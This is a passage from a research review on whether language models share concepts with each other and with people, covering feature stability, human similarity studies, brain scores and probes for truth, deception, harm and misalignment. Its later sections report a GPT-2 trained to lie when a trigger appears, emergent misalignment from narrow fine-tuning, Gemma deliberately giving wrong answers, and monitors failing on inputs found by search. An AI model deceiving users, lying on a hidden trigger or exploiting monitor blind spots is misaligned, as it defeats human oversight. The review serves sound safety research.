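Each of these comparisons used dictionaries trained on a single model, so differences between models can't explain the mismatches. A low match rate between two models is therefore weak evidence that they learned different features, unless it is well below the rate for two dictionaries trained on one of them.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation for many of the mismatches. The unstable features in one dictionary covered nearly the same subspace as those in another, but the dictionaries divided it differently, as in the (2.2, 1.6) example, where two sets of directions describe the same vector equally well.

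The researchers reproduced the effect in artificial data with known features. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space and put 20 of them in a single plane. Dictionaries trained from different starting points almost always recovered the other 80. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane. Shared subspaces are therefore enough to produce unstable features, but they may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

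Removing unstable features also did much less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features' descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable features more often involved phrases and broader meanings. An evaluator could reasonably give more weight to a feature that appears in nearly every run.

Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the features were still unstable. Ghosh and colleagues explain why more data may not be enough. Their proof that two dictionaries will come to match assumes, among other things, that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features and that training gets close to one of them. If several different dictionaries are equally good, training on more data can still produce a different one each time.

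The design of the autoencoder also affects the result. In the GPT-2 experiments, an older design that penalises activity produced almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variation in the model's representations, compared with 89% for TopK at a similar number of active features. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) shows that if the encoder and decoder have to use the same directions, with fixed lengths and no added constants, training pushes features that are active together towards right angles, while looser designs let them overlap. Some of the geometry in a dictionary may therefore come from the autoencoder.

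Some of the differences come from the networks themselves, not the autoencoder. Li and colleagues compared units directly and still found that the networks shared subspaces but had different directions within them. For safety work, this suggests looking for subspaces as well as single directions, since a detector that uses a whole subspace could work on another model even when no single feature carries over.

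Separately trained dictionaries probably understate how much two models have in common, while shared dictionaries may overstate it because their training rewards agreement.

### When two features count as the same

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four senses of universality. Two models may produce the same outputs for the same inputs, reach them by the same steps, represent the same information, or have individual components that do the same job. Models can be alike in one sense but not another, just as two programs can both sort a list correctly with different algorithms. Much of the apparent conflict in the evidence comes from comparing results about different senses. For example, a shared dictionary mainly shows that models represent similar information, whereas the GPT-2 study looked for matching components.

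Even within one sense, it is unclear where one feature ends and another begins. In Grindrod's example, a small dictionary has features for "circle", "square", "red", "blue" and "green", and a text about a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary could instead have six features, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that the same text activates only "blue square". Both dictionaries can represent the same coloured shapes, but they have no features in common.

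The usual similarity threshold doesn't handle combined features well. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and contribute equally to the direction for "blue square", that direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of them. This is just above the threshold, so "blue square" would count as the same feature as both "blue" and "square".

A related problem is absorption. If a dictionary had one feature for women's names and another for the name "Lily", every "Lily" would activate both. Training favours fewer active features, so it may instead produce a feature for all women's names except "Lily". Someone reading a list of examples could easily label this feature "women's names" and miss the exception. Another model's dictionary might have a different exception under the same label.

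Grindrod uses these cases to argue that features are not the basic parts from which a model builds meanings. He compares an autoencoder to someone who prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten vertical strips. Some strips would fit several words, but that wouldn't make them parts of those words' meanings. The comparison is a little harsh, since a strip usually has no meaning and many features respond to recognisable things. But it shows why a good reconstruction doesn't prove that a dictionary's features are the units the model uses.

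Grindrod's alternative is a form of holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. On this view, two models represent a word in the same way to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. He thinks features can be part of the same network of neighbours, so two models could share a feature even if its direction differed between them, or even if their spaces had different numbers of dimensions.

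This definition fits the evidence that models agree more on which items are neighbours than on the exact distances between them. It also makes sameness a matter of degree, which is a problem for anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer about a particular feature. The measured degree could change with the list of possible neighbours, just as neighbour scores fell in larger collections.

### Features that people can name

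Researchers tend to notice and report features they can name. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually had clear interpretations, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features were 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have a description with a perfect score. A survey of well-known, nameable features would therefore overstate how common universality is.

A clear name is also weak evidence that a feature is real. Researchers often have a language model describe the texts that activate a feature, then score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other texts. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some of the features still received high scores, but very few of them reappeared when the researchers trained another dictionary. The researchers could therefore detect the problem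 by checking reproducibility, but not from the descriptions.

A feature can have a good description without being reproducible. One of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, but the other dictionary had no similar feature. A researcher who had trained only that one would not have known the feature was missing.

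Many features remain unnamed. In Ognev and colleagues' tests, automatic descriptions were clear enough in only about 11% of cases for the shared dictionary and 4% to 10% for the separate ones. They also searched for shared features directly, starting from 13 types of concept reported in earlier studies. They rejected most of the candidates and described only those that passed. This is a sensible way to confirm that particular human concepts are shared, but it can't show what fraction of all features they represent.

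Features without a clear description could be artefacts of the autoencoder or real concepts for which people have no word. Methods that keep only nameable features leave out both, so their results provide little evidence about whether models share concepts that humans lack.

### Shared representations and different reasoning

Two models that share a feature may use it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They recorded each model's representations at the last token of the problem, before the model began its answer.

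Usama and Chang then divided each model's layers at the point where a linear probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Measured by CKA, which compares whole tables of similarities, the average similarity between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode a problem in similar ways but do different things with it.

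The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). A neighbour-based score showed the same pattern. On the harder problems, the models spread their attention more evenly over the text, and Usama and Chang think this makes their representations more alike. Mathematics was the exception, with scores of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are only a few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work similarly, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

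These findings count against treating similarity as a sign of understanding, but they are weaker evidence about reasoning. Untrained networks with random weights had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. An untrained network still passes along information about the text it receives, so much of the similarity in the early layers may have little to do with learning. The low similarity in later layers might partly reflect different tokenizers, since the models have to prepare their answers in different sets of tokens. Another comparison in the paper gives a score of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The recordings also stop before the answer begins, so they miss any reasoning a model does while writing.

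Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a probe to predict when one model would answer correctly and applied it to another. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. The models may hardly use this information, or there may have been little to remove, since the probe barely beat guessing.

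Ognev and colleagues provide more direct evidence about single features. When they increased the activity of the same shared feature in different models, the outputs shifted towards the same concept. But scores for how strongly each feature affected a model's output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. The features' descriptions were much more consistent across models than their effects, so an evaluator could reuse a feature's label in a new model as a starting point but would still have to test what the feature does there.

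## Do model concepts match human concepts?

Apart from colour words and the chess concepts that probes found in AlphaZero, most of the evidence so far compares models with other models. Researchers often assume that the results extend to people. But two models could rely on a pattern that no person uses, and only data about people can rule this out. Without such data, an evaluator could find the same feature in both models and give it the same wrong human label.

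### The odd-one-out task

Psychologists often infer a person's concepts from their choices. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Whether two objects seem alike can depend on the third. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), a tomato and milk go together as food if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

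The standard set of 1,854 everyday objects gives 1.06 billion possible triplets. Researchers collected 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people, about 0.44% of the total, and used a statistical model to predict the rest. The model gives each object a weight on each of several dimensions. No weight is negative, and a penalty keeps most of them at or near zero, because a few properties are usually enough to describe an object. The similarity s of two objects is the inner product of their weights. The probability that a participant pairs objects i and j, leaving out k, is:

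P(i, j) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

Training adjusts the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Researchers then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it.

Suppose the tomato, milk and wine each have a weight of 2 on "food", milk and wine also have a weight of 1 on "drink", and the table has a weight of 0 on both. The tomato and milk then have a similarity of 4, and milk and wine have a similarity of 5. Given the tomato, milk and table, the model predicts that 96% of people will leave out the table. Given the tomato, milk and wine, it predicts that 58% will leave out the tomato and the rest will split evenly between milk and wine.

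People often disagree about a triplet, which limits how accurately any method can predict a single choice. This limit, called the noise ceiling, is about 67% for human choices. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

### Dimensions in people and language models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same 4.7 million triplets to ChatGPT-3.5, as names and descriptions, and to Gemini Pro Vision, as photographs. They extracted 66 dimensions from each model's choices and compared them with 66 dimensions from human choices.

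| | People | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices predicted by the dimensions | 64.1% | 56.7% | 63.4% |
| Noise ceiling | 67.2% | 65.1% | 73.8% |
| Dimensions strongly correlated with a human one | – | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 |

The first two rows show how well the dimensions predict each system's own choices, not how often the models agreed with people. The last row, where "strong" means a correlation above 0.4, is better evidence about shared concepts. With a looser threshold of 0.2, people and both models shared 38 dimensions, including ones for animals, food, electronics and transport.

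Many of the human dimensions that the models lacked were visual, such as "red", "black" and "tubular". ChatGPT-3.5 received no images, but Gemini did and still had no dimension for red or black. Language models can arrange colour words much as people do, so they may differ from people in how much weight they give colour when comparing objects. The models also had narrower categories than people, such as "livestock" and "frozen treats". Du and colleagues point out that people can recognise livestock and may group them under a broader dimension.

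A model's answers may also differ from its internal representations. For Qwen2-VL, a model that processes both images and text, similarities based on its answers had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, while those based on its internal image vectors had a correlation of only 0.42. A safety claim about representations can't rely on human-like answers alone, since a model might produce them partly because it was trained on people's descriptions of objects.

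### When the same label covers different things

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler et al., 2024) simulated 20 million odd-one-out choices directly from the representations of VGG-16, an older image classifier. In each set of three photographs, the two with the most similar vectors in a late layer formed a pair, and the third counted as the odd one out. These choices yielded 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people.

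The two sets of similarities had an overall correlation of 0.55, and the best-matched individual dimensions reached about 0.80. Most of the human dimensions concerned what an object is or what it is for, while more of the network's dimensions were visual or mixed. People and the network often made the same choice for different reasons.

Mahner and colleagues compared a network dimension that looked like "animal" with its human counterpart and found that some animals scored very low in the network, while cages and mesh scored high. Photographs of animals often contain cages, so the "animal" label would have seemed right in many cases. Standard interpretability methods, such as heatmaps of the important parts of a picture and generated images that strongly activate a dimension, also seemed to support the labels people gave the network's dimensions. An evaluator who checked only the highest-scoring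 examples could make the same mistake with a feature labelled "deception".

### Three levels of category

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature*) used three kinds of triplet. Some contained objects from broadly different categories, some contained objects from a single category, and some tested the boundary between categories. The table shows how often vision models gave the most common human answer, before and after extra training on human-like judgements.

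| Triplets | Before | After | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A model can score higher than the human figure because it only has to match the majority, which individual people often fail to do.

Before the extra training, the models did best at the boundaries of categories. They did worse on finer distinctions and on broader groupings, where the weakest model barely beat guessing. In one model, lizards were close to plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. This qualifies the earlier finding that vision and language models share broad categories, because agreement that dogs belong together does not imply agreement that dogs belong with fish rather than ferns.

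For the extra training, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one model with a linear transformation to imitate human choices, then used it to produce a large set of judgements for training the others. A linear transformation can only reweight and recombine what a representation already contains, so much of the human structure must have been in the original representation, even though it had little influence on which images were close together. The training also made the models more similar to one another. If they had already converged on human categories by themselves, the training could not have increased their similarity as much.

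The model that best fits human choices is not always the right one. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human choices, used each fitted model to generate artificial answers, and found that the model that generated the answers did not always fit them best.

### Do more capable models match people better?

If the structure of the world leads capable systems to similar representations, more capable models should also become more like people. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that the size and architecture of vision models had essentially no effect on how well they matched human similarity judgements. Training data and objectives mattered much more. The models' representations matched human concepts of food and animals well, but not those of royal and sports-related objects.

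*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in 77 open models, mostly language models, with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. Each made 35,000 similarity judgements about 128 objects. Models trained to follow instructions matched people better, but the number of parameters made little difference. Training models to be useful to people may therefore produce some of the match, or models that can follow instructions may just be better at doing the task.

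### Typicality

Human categories have an internal structure. For example, most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and others collected ratings of how typical items are of their categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used these ratings to test more than 40 language models on 1,049 items from 34 categories.

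They first grouped the items by the similarity of their vectors and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, models typically scored about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

They then measured how close each item was to its category's name, such as "robin" and "penguin" to "bird". The correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT, but below 0.15 for most models of the kind now used as chatbots. The layers that best separated the categories were even worse at capturing typicality. The models may still encode typicality in some other way, which this test would miss.

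Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress information more efficiently than people but lose nuance in doing so. Their measure gives better scores to groups whose members have similar vectors. Part of the models' advantage may come from the grouping method, which directly minimises the spread within each group, whereas human categories did not develop with that aim.

A similar gap appears with figurative language. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models agreed with people more on ratings of individual sentences than on the pattern of similarities between sentences. In the second of two studies, the correlations for sarcasm and Gen Z slang were 0.55 to 0.75 between models and people, compared with at least 0.95 between groups of people.

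How closely models match people also depends on the type of concept. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. Models trained only on text matched people well on features unrelated to the senses or movement and worst on those related to movement. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) collected ratings of 766 words on ten dimensions from 20 people and five language models, then tested how well the ratings explained the similarity between a storyteller's brain activity and that of 22 listeners. Larger models were closer to people, but the biggest differences were in animacy, emotion and social content. These dimensions are more relevant to deception than an object's color is,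 although the ratings covered single words without context.

### Comparing models with brains

Most comparisons between language models and brains use an encoding model. A scanner records a person's brain activity while they read or hear a text, and a language model processes the same text. Researchers fit a linear map from the model's representations to some of the recordings, then test how well it predicts the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is called the brain score.

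López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies and read them as support for the Platonic hypothesis. Several of the studies found that larger models had higher brain-alignment scores. But in one study, this trend weakened or reversed once the researchers corrected for the greater number of entries in larger models' vectors.

Timing can also inflate brain scores. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made a few seconds apart are alike. If researchers assign recordings at random to training and test sets, a test recording will often have near neighbours in the training set. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) built features that indicated only which passage a recording came from and how close it was to others in that passage. These features contained no language, but they scored very high with random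 assignment. When the researchers kept neighbouring recordings in the same set, the ranking of one model's layers by brain score almost reversed.

Hadidi, Feghhi, Song and colleagues found that, on the datasets they examined, simple signals such as a word's position and the rate at which words arrive predicted brain activity about as well as trained language models did. The same signals fully explained the scores of untrained models. The researchers add that many studies avoid these problems.

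*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied much stricter controls to three main datasets. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat a simple baseline, but none of those also beat the best-performing control. The controls included random features and real features shifted in time. The method did detect known signals, including similarities between brain recordings. Jia does not claim that this result holds for all language models, and some tests had few usable recordings.

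*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) tested 47 vision models against brain recordings of people watching short videos. Models with very different designs and training had nearly equal scores, and by one measure the best models predicted a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain did. The paper then compared how similar each brain region was to every other region. This pattern of similarities was stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce it.

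Other evidence suggests that the similarity is real. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found correlations with brain activity only for models trained on human language, and these remained after a correction for vector size. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found similar patterns in Mandarin, English and French, though it attributes them more to stable word meanings than to shared language processing. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well, and the models became worse at tests of meaning and grammar. This suggests that the similarity is useful, but the training may also have damaged other information.

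Brain scores are weak evidence about any particular concept, because they average over whole texts and a high score fits many accounts of what the model and the brain share.

### Agreement that breaks under pressure

All these studies use ordinary inputs, such as photographs of everyday objects, common words and stories. Two systems can agree on nearly all such inputs and still disagree on inputs found by searching for disagreements.

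Adversarial images are the best-known example of a mismatch between model and human concepts. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. An attacker can calculate how changing each number would affect a classifier's score for "toaster", then adjust all of them slightly to raise that score. Each change is too small to notice, but together they can make the classifier confidently label an apple as a toaster.

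Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that many images altered to fool one network also fooled others, including networks trained on different images. Models can therefore agree with one another and be wrong by human standards. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues investigated why in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered pictures so that a classifier put them in the wrong category, then labeled each picture with that category. The dataset would look mislabeled to a person, yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary photographs far better than chance.

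The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about what photographs show. Models can converge on genuine regularities in their data that people do not use, so agreement between models, and even accuracy about the world, does not guarantee that their concepts match human ones.

Model metamers are inputs that a network treats as the same but people perceive as different, the reverse of adversarial images. The name comes from colour vision, where two different mixtures of light can look identical. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded a network's activity for a natural image or sound, then adjusted noise until it produced almost the same activity at a chosen layer. The network gave both inputs the same label, but people usually couldn't recognise the metamers made from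 late layers.

Other networks often failed to recognise these metamers too. The networks labelled ordinary inputs alike but had learned to ignore different features of their inputs. Training on adversarial examples made the metamers easier for people to recognise, so the mismatch depends partly on the training method.

Architecture can also matter. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduces classifiers that process each image at several resolutions and combine the results. To fool such a classifier, a change has to work at every resolution, which is hard to do with fine noise. Attacks on these classifiers produced changes that make sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the attack added a dark outline and used the cloud's white areas as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it coloured the elephant green and added spikes.

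These pictures suggest that a classifier's concepts can match ours well beyond ordinary photographs if its design rules out some alternatives. This supports the view that whether models share our concepts depends on their design and training. But other researchers, including Jie Zhang and Nicholas Carlini, soon defeated much of the defence with stronger attacks, so the sensible-looking changes were only the ones that the first attacks found.

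A high similarity score suggests that a model and a person will usually agree on inputs like those in the test. That may be enough for a monitor that reads ordinary conversations, but not if an attacker or the training process searches for inputs or outputs that the monitor misjudges, because such a search can find the rare cases where the model's concept differs from the human one.

### What would show that a machine has a concept?

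The January 2026 talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* starts from the methods scientists already use to test for concepts in other uncertain cases, such as animals, infants and people with brain injuries. It suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. It adds that these patterns may reveal something essential to the meaning of "concept" that earlier research overlooked because every system it studied had it.

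Human and model concepts may differ in how consistent they are across tasks. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) measured the same concepts by asking people and GPT-3 for feature lists, odd-one-out style choices and direct similarity ratings. People's answers to all three implied much the same structure, but GPT-3's did not. One set of GPT-3's answers explained 82% of the variation in distances based on people's feature lists. It explained less than half of the variation in distances based on GPT-3's own lists, after the study checked which features the model would confirm.

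A model can therefore match people well on each of several tasks without having one stable concept behind its answers. By this standard, a model has a single concept of lying only if its answers are consistent when it defines a lie, recognises one in a story and rates how dishonest a statement is. GPT-3 is far behind current models, so its failure is weak evidence about them, but the test would work on any of them because it needs only a model's answers.

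## Do models share the concepts that safety words name?

Most of the evidence for convergence concerns objects, scenes, numbers and everyday words, but safety claims depend on concepts such as truth, deception and harm. Researchers have mainly studied these by looking for a single direction in a model's representations that corresponds to each concept. A common method starts with two sets of texts, such as true and false statements, and subtracts one average from the other:

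v = (average h for true statements) − (average h for false statements)

Here h is the model's vector for a statement and v is the direction. To detect the concept in a new text, researchers measure how far the text's vector points along v. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, they can steer the model by adding αv to h as it runs, where α sets the strength. They can also ablate the direction by removing the part of h that lies along it.

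A model needs some concept of deception to predict what happens next in a crime novel, so finding a direction in its representations that responds to lies would be unsurprising. Detecting that direction doesn't show that the concept influences what the model tells an evaluator. To show such influence, researchers have to change the model's representations, as steering does, or its training, and see whether its behavior changes.

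### Truth

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported a direction that separates true statements from false ones, even on new topics and in negated sentences. A probe could appear to do this just by picking up on wording. To check, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier only on the words and short phrases in statements about cities and the negations of those statements, then tested it on negated statements about Spanish–English translations. The classifier was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while the published probes for two Llama-2 models were right 96% and 99% of the time.

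Negation still causes errors in some layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements without the word "not". The probes were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they misclassified nearly all negated statements. In the middle layers, they classified both kinds well.

A model of truth directions from Bürger and colleagues (2024) suggests a reason. It uses two directions:

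h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, works for both kinds of statement, while the effect of t_P reverses under negation. A probe trained only on ordinary statements learns t_G + t_P, but true and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. The inner product of the two is:

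(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

The probe therefore gives reversed answers wherever t_P is longer than t_G. An early layer might mostly represent whether "Paris" and "France" go together, which is a good test of whether "Paris is in France" is true but gives the wrong answer for "Paris is not in France".

*Social Priors* (2026) used this method to find a general truth direction in Qwen3-32B, then applied it unchanged to 15 versions of the model. The direction scored 0.94 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and fine-tuning did not lower its scores. But with false alarms limited to 1%, it typically caught only half of the cases it should have.

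Transfer between different kinds of task is much less reliable. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the directions for correct answers were nearly at right angles to one another across seven datasets. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on questions about popular misconceptions scored below chance on one other dataset. Training on several datasets at once improved the score on science questions by 31 percentage points for Qwen2-7B and 42 for Mistral-7B, though older GPT-2 models gained at most about 5 points.

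More capable models may have a more unified concept of truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that some models had no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models represented truth more consistently when a statement was negated. This fits the view that concepts converge as capabilities grow. But a truth direction alone can't identify deception, because people and models can mislead with true statements and can say false things by mistake.

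### Deception

Researchers can separate deception from wording by keeping the model's words the same. Natarajan and colleagues told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then had it begin the same sentence about blue whales in both cases. A probe trained on such pairs can't rely on differences in the answer's text, although it might learn to detect the instruction.

Another problem is telling a lie from an honest mistake. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained one GPT-2 model to answer questions correctly unless a trigger appeared, in which case it should answer wrongly, and trained another on only the wrong answers. Nyoma measured how much of each model's activity lay outside its eight main directions. For the smaller GPT-2, this was 0.165 for the first model when the trigger appeared and 0.077 for the model that had never learned the right answers. Both gave the same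 wrong answers, so wrongness can't explain the difference. The trigger might explain part of it, since it appeared only in the first model's prompts.

Nyoma also trained a probe on lies from one family of models and tested it on two others. To make the models comparable, the study described each text by its similarity to other texts instead of by its raw vectors. The probe's average score was 0.933 out of 1, but only 0.821 when the method of getting the models to lie also changed. Many of the lies came from prompts that proposed a game of fiction, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions, so the probe may partly have detected the difference between playing a game and answering a question. Nyoma acknowledges this possibility for the related tests across subjects.

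The direction was much less useful for changing behaviour. Adding it to an honest model's representations produced incoherent text instead of lies, and subtracting it from a lying model's representations did not produce the truth in any of eight attempts. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that success at detecting deception did not go along with success at controlling it. A direction can be good evidence that a model is lying without being part of what makes it lie, just as a blush can reveal embarrassment without causing it.

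### Harm and refusal

There is better evidence that the concept of harm affects what a model does. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement that the user intended to do something harmful with the answer.

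Goel and colleagues traced this to the model's attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. Features that respond to harmful intent interacted with features related to refusal, and together they reduced certain heads' attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. The researchers present the work as preliminary, but it links a representation of harm to a change in the model's behavior.

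The model withheld an answer from someone with bad intentions, but this may not be strategic deception. Its accuracy of 48.1% on two-choice questions is about what guessing would produce. That result fits a mechanism that keeps the model from finding the right answer at least as well as it fits a plan to give the wrong one.

Smith and colleagues tried a similar prompt on another model, Gemma 3 27B. They asked for a single letter and said that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's goal. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to say so. Smith and colleagues think Gemma may have been combining its tendency to refuse with the instruction to reply with one letter, though it may also have tried to deceive the user and failed to hide it.

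### One direction for bad behaviour?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in models trained to write insecure code, and later studies produced it by training models on harmful or risky advice about medicine, finance and sports. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different datasets developed very similar directions for misaligned behaviour, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Directions from one model could also suppress bad behaviour in another. This could mean that the models had a general concept of bad conduct that each kind of training used.

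In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the components involved in emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they averaged the difference between its representations of misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model in that direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Three random lists of five would share even one head less than once in 1,000 tries. However, some heads might matter in any fine-tuned version of this model.

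They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output and measured how often its answers were misaligned:

| Training data | No change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the heads' output in one copy with the output from another, this typically restored 59% to 119% of the heads' effect on the receiving copy's preference for misaligned answers. The tests used only nine prompts, but they show that similar components influence behavior in all three copies.

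However, all three datasets consist of people asking for advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of training data, including a set of unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the data as computer code without changing its content.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
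|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Harmful medical advice had more in common with odd musical tastes than with the same medical advice written as code. If the direction represented only harm, one would expect the opposite. It may partly represent a style of conversation, or something broader than harm, such as saying things most people would disapprove of.

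Li and colleagues also tested the directions by ablation. An Olmo model trained on harmful medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model increased it to 15.28%. A developer who assumed that every model had the same "misalignment direction" could have more than tripled this model's rate of misaligned answers.

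Their alternative explanation is that bad behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. The closer the original model's representation of a prompt was to that of the average training example, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly found that misalignment carried over well to new subjects but much less to new tasks, such as giving critiques instead of tutoring.

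### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues' persona vectors (2025) are directions in a model's representations that correspond to character traits, such as evil. The method for finding them needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It averages the model's representations with and without the trait, then subtracts one average from the other (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Developers can then monitor the direction, or steer against it to suppress the trait. Later work found directions for both ends of each of the "Big Five" personality traits that psychologists use, and combined them to control several traits at once.

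This is some of the best evidence that human words for character can pick out directions that affect a model's conduct. But the direction for evil comes from comparing a model told to be evil with one told to be kind, so it might represent playing an evil character on request rather than acting badly without being asked.

Li and colleagues found that models with emergent misalignment gave less evil answers as prompts became less like the training data. When they instead told the original models to be evil, they found no consistent pattern of this kind across four models. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not simply a switch to an evil persona.

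### Moving a direction to another model

Most of these comparisons involve copies of a single model. Copies start with the same representations, so the same direction can keep its meaning in all of them. With two different models, researchers first have to translate. They run the same texts through both and fit a linear map, h_large ≈ A h_small + c, where A is a table of weights and c is a constant. A steering direction is a difference between two vectors, so the constant cancels:

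(A h₁ + c) − (A h₂ + c) = A (h₁ − h₂)

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used such a map to transfer directions from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. The directions were meant to make the model answer in a particular language. For some languages, the transferred direction worked about as well as one found in the larger model, but for others it hardly worked. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes using the same approach to steer large models with directions from small ones.

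If a direction for a language can fail to carry over between these two models, which come from the same developer and family, evaluators can't assume that a direction for honesty will carry over. They would need to test it in each new model. The language of a reply is easy to check, but it is much harder to define a successful test for honesty.

### Why deception detectors are hard to validate

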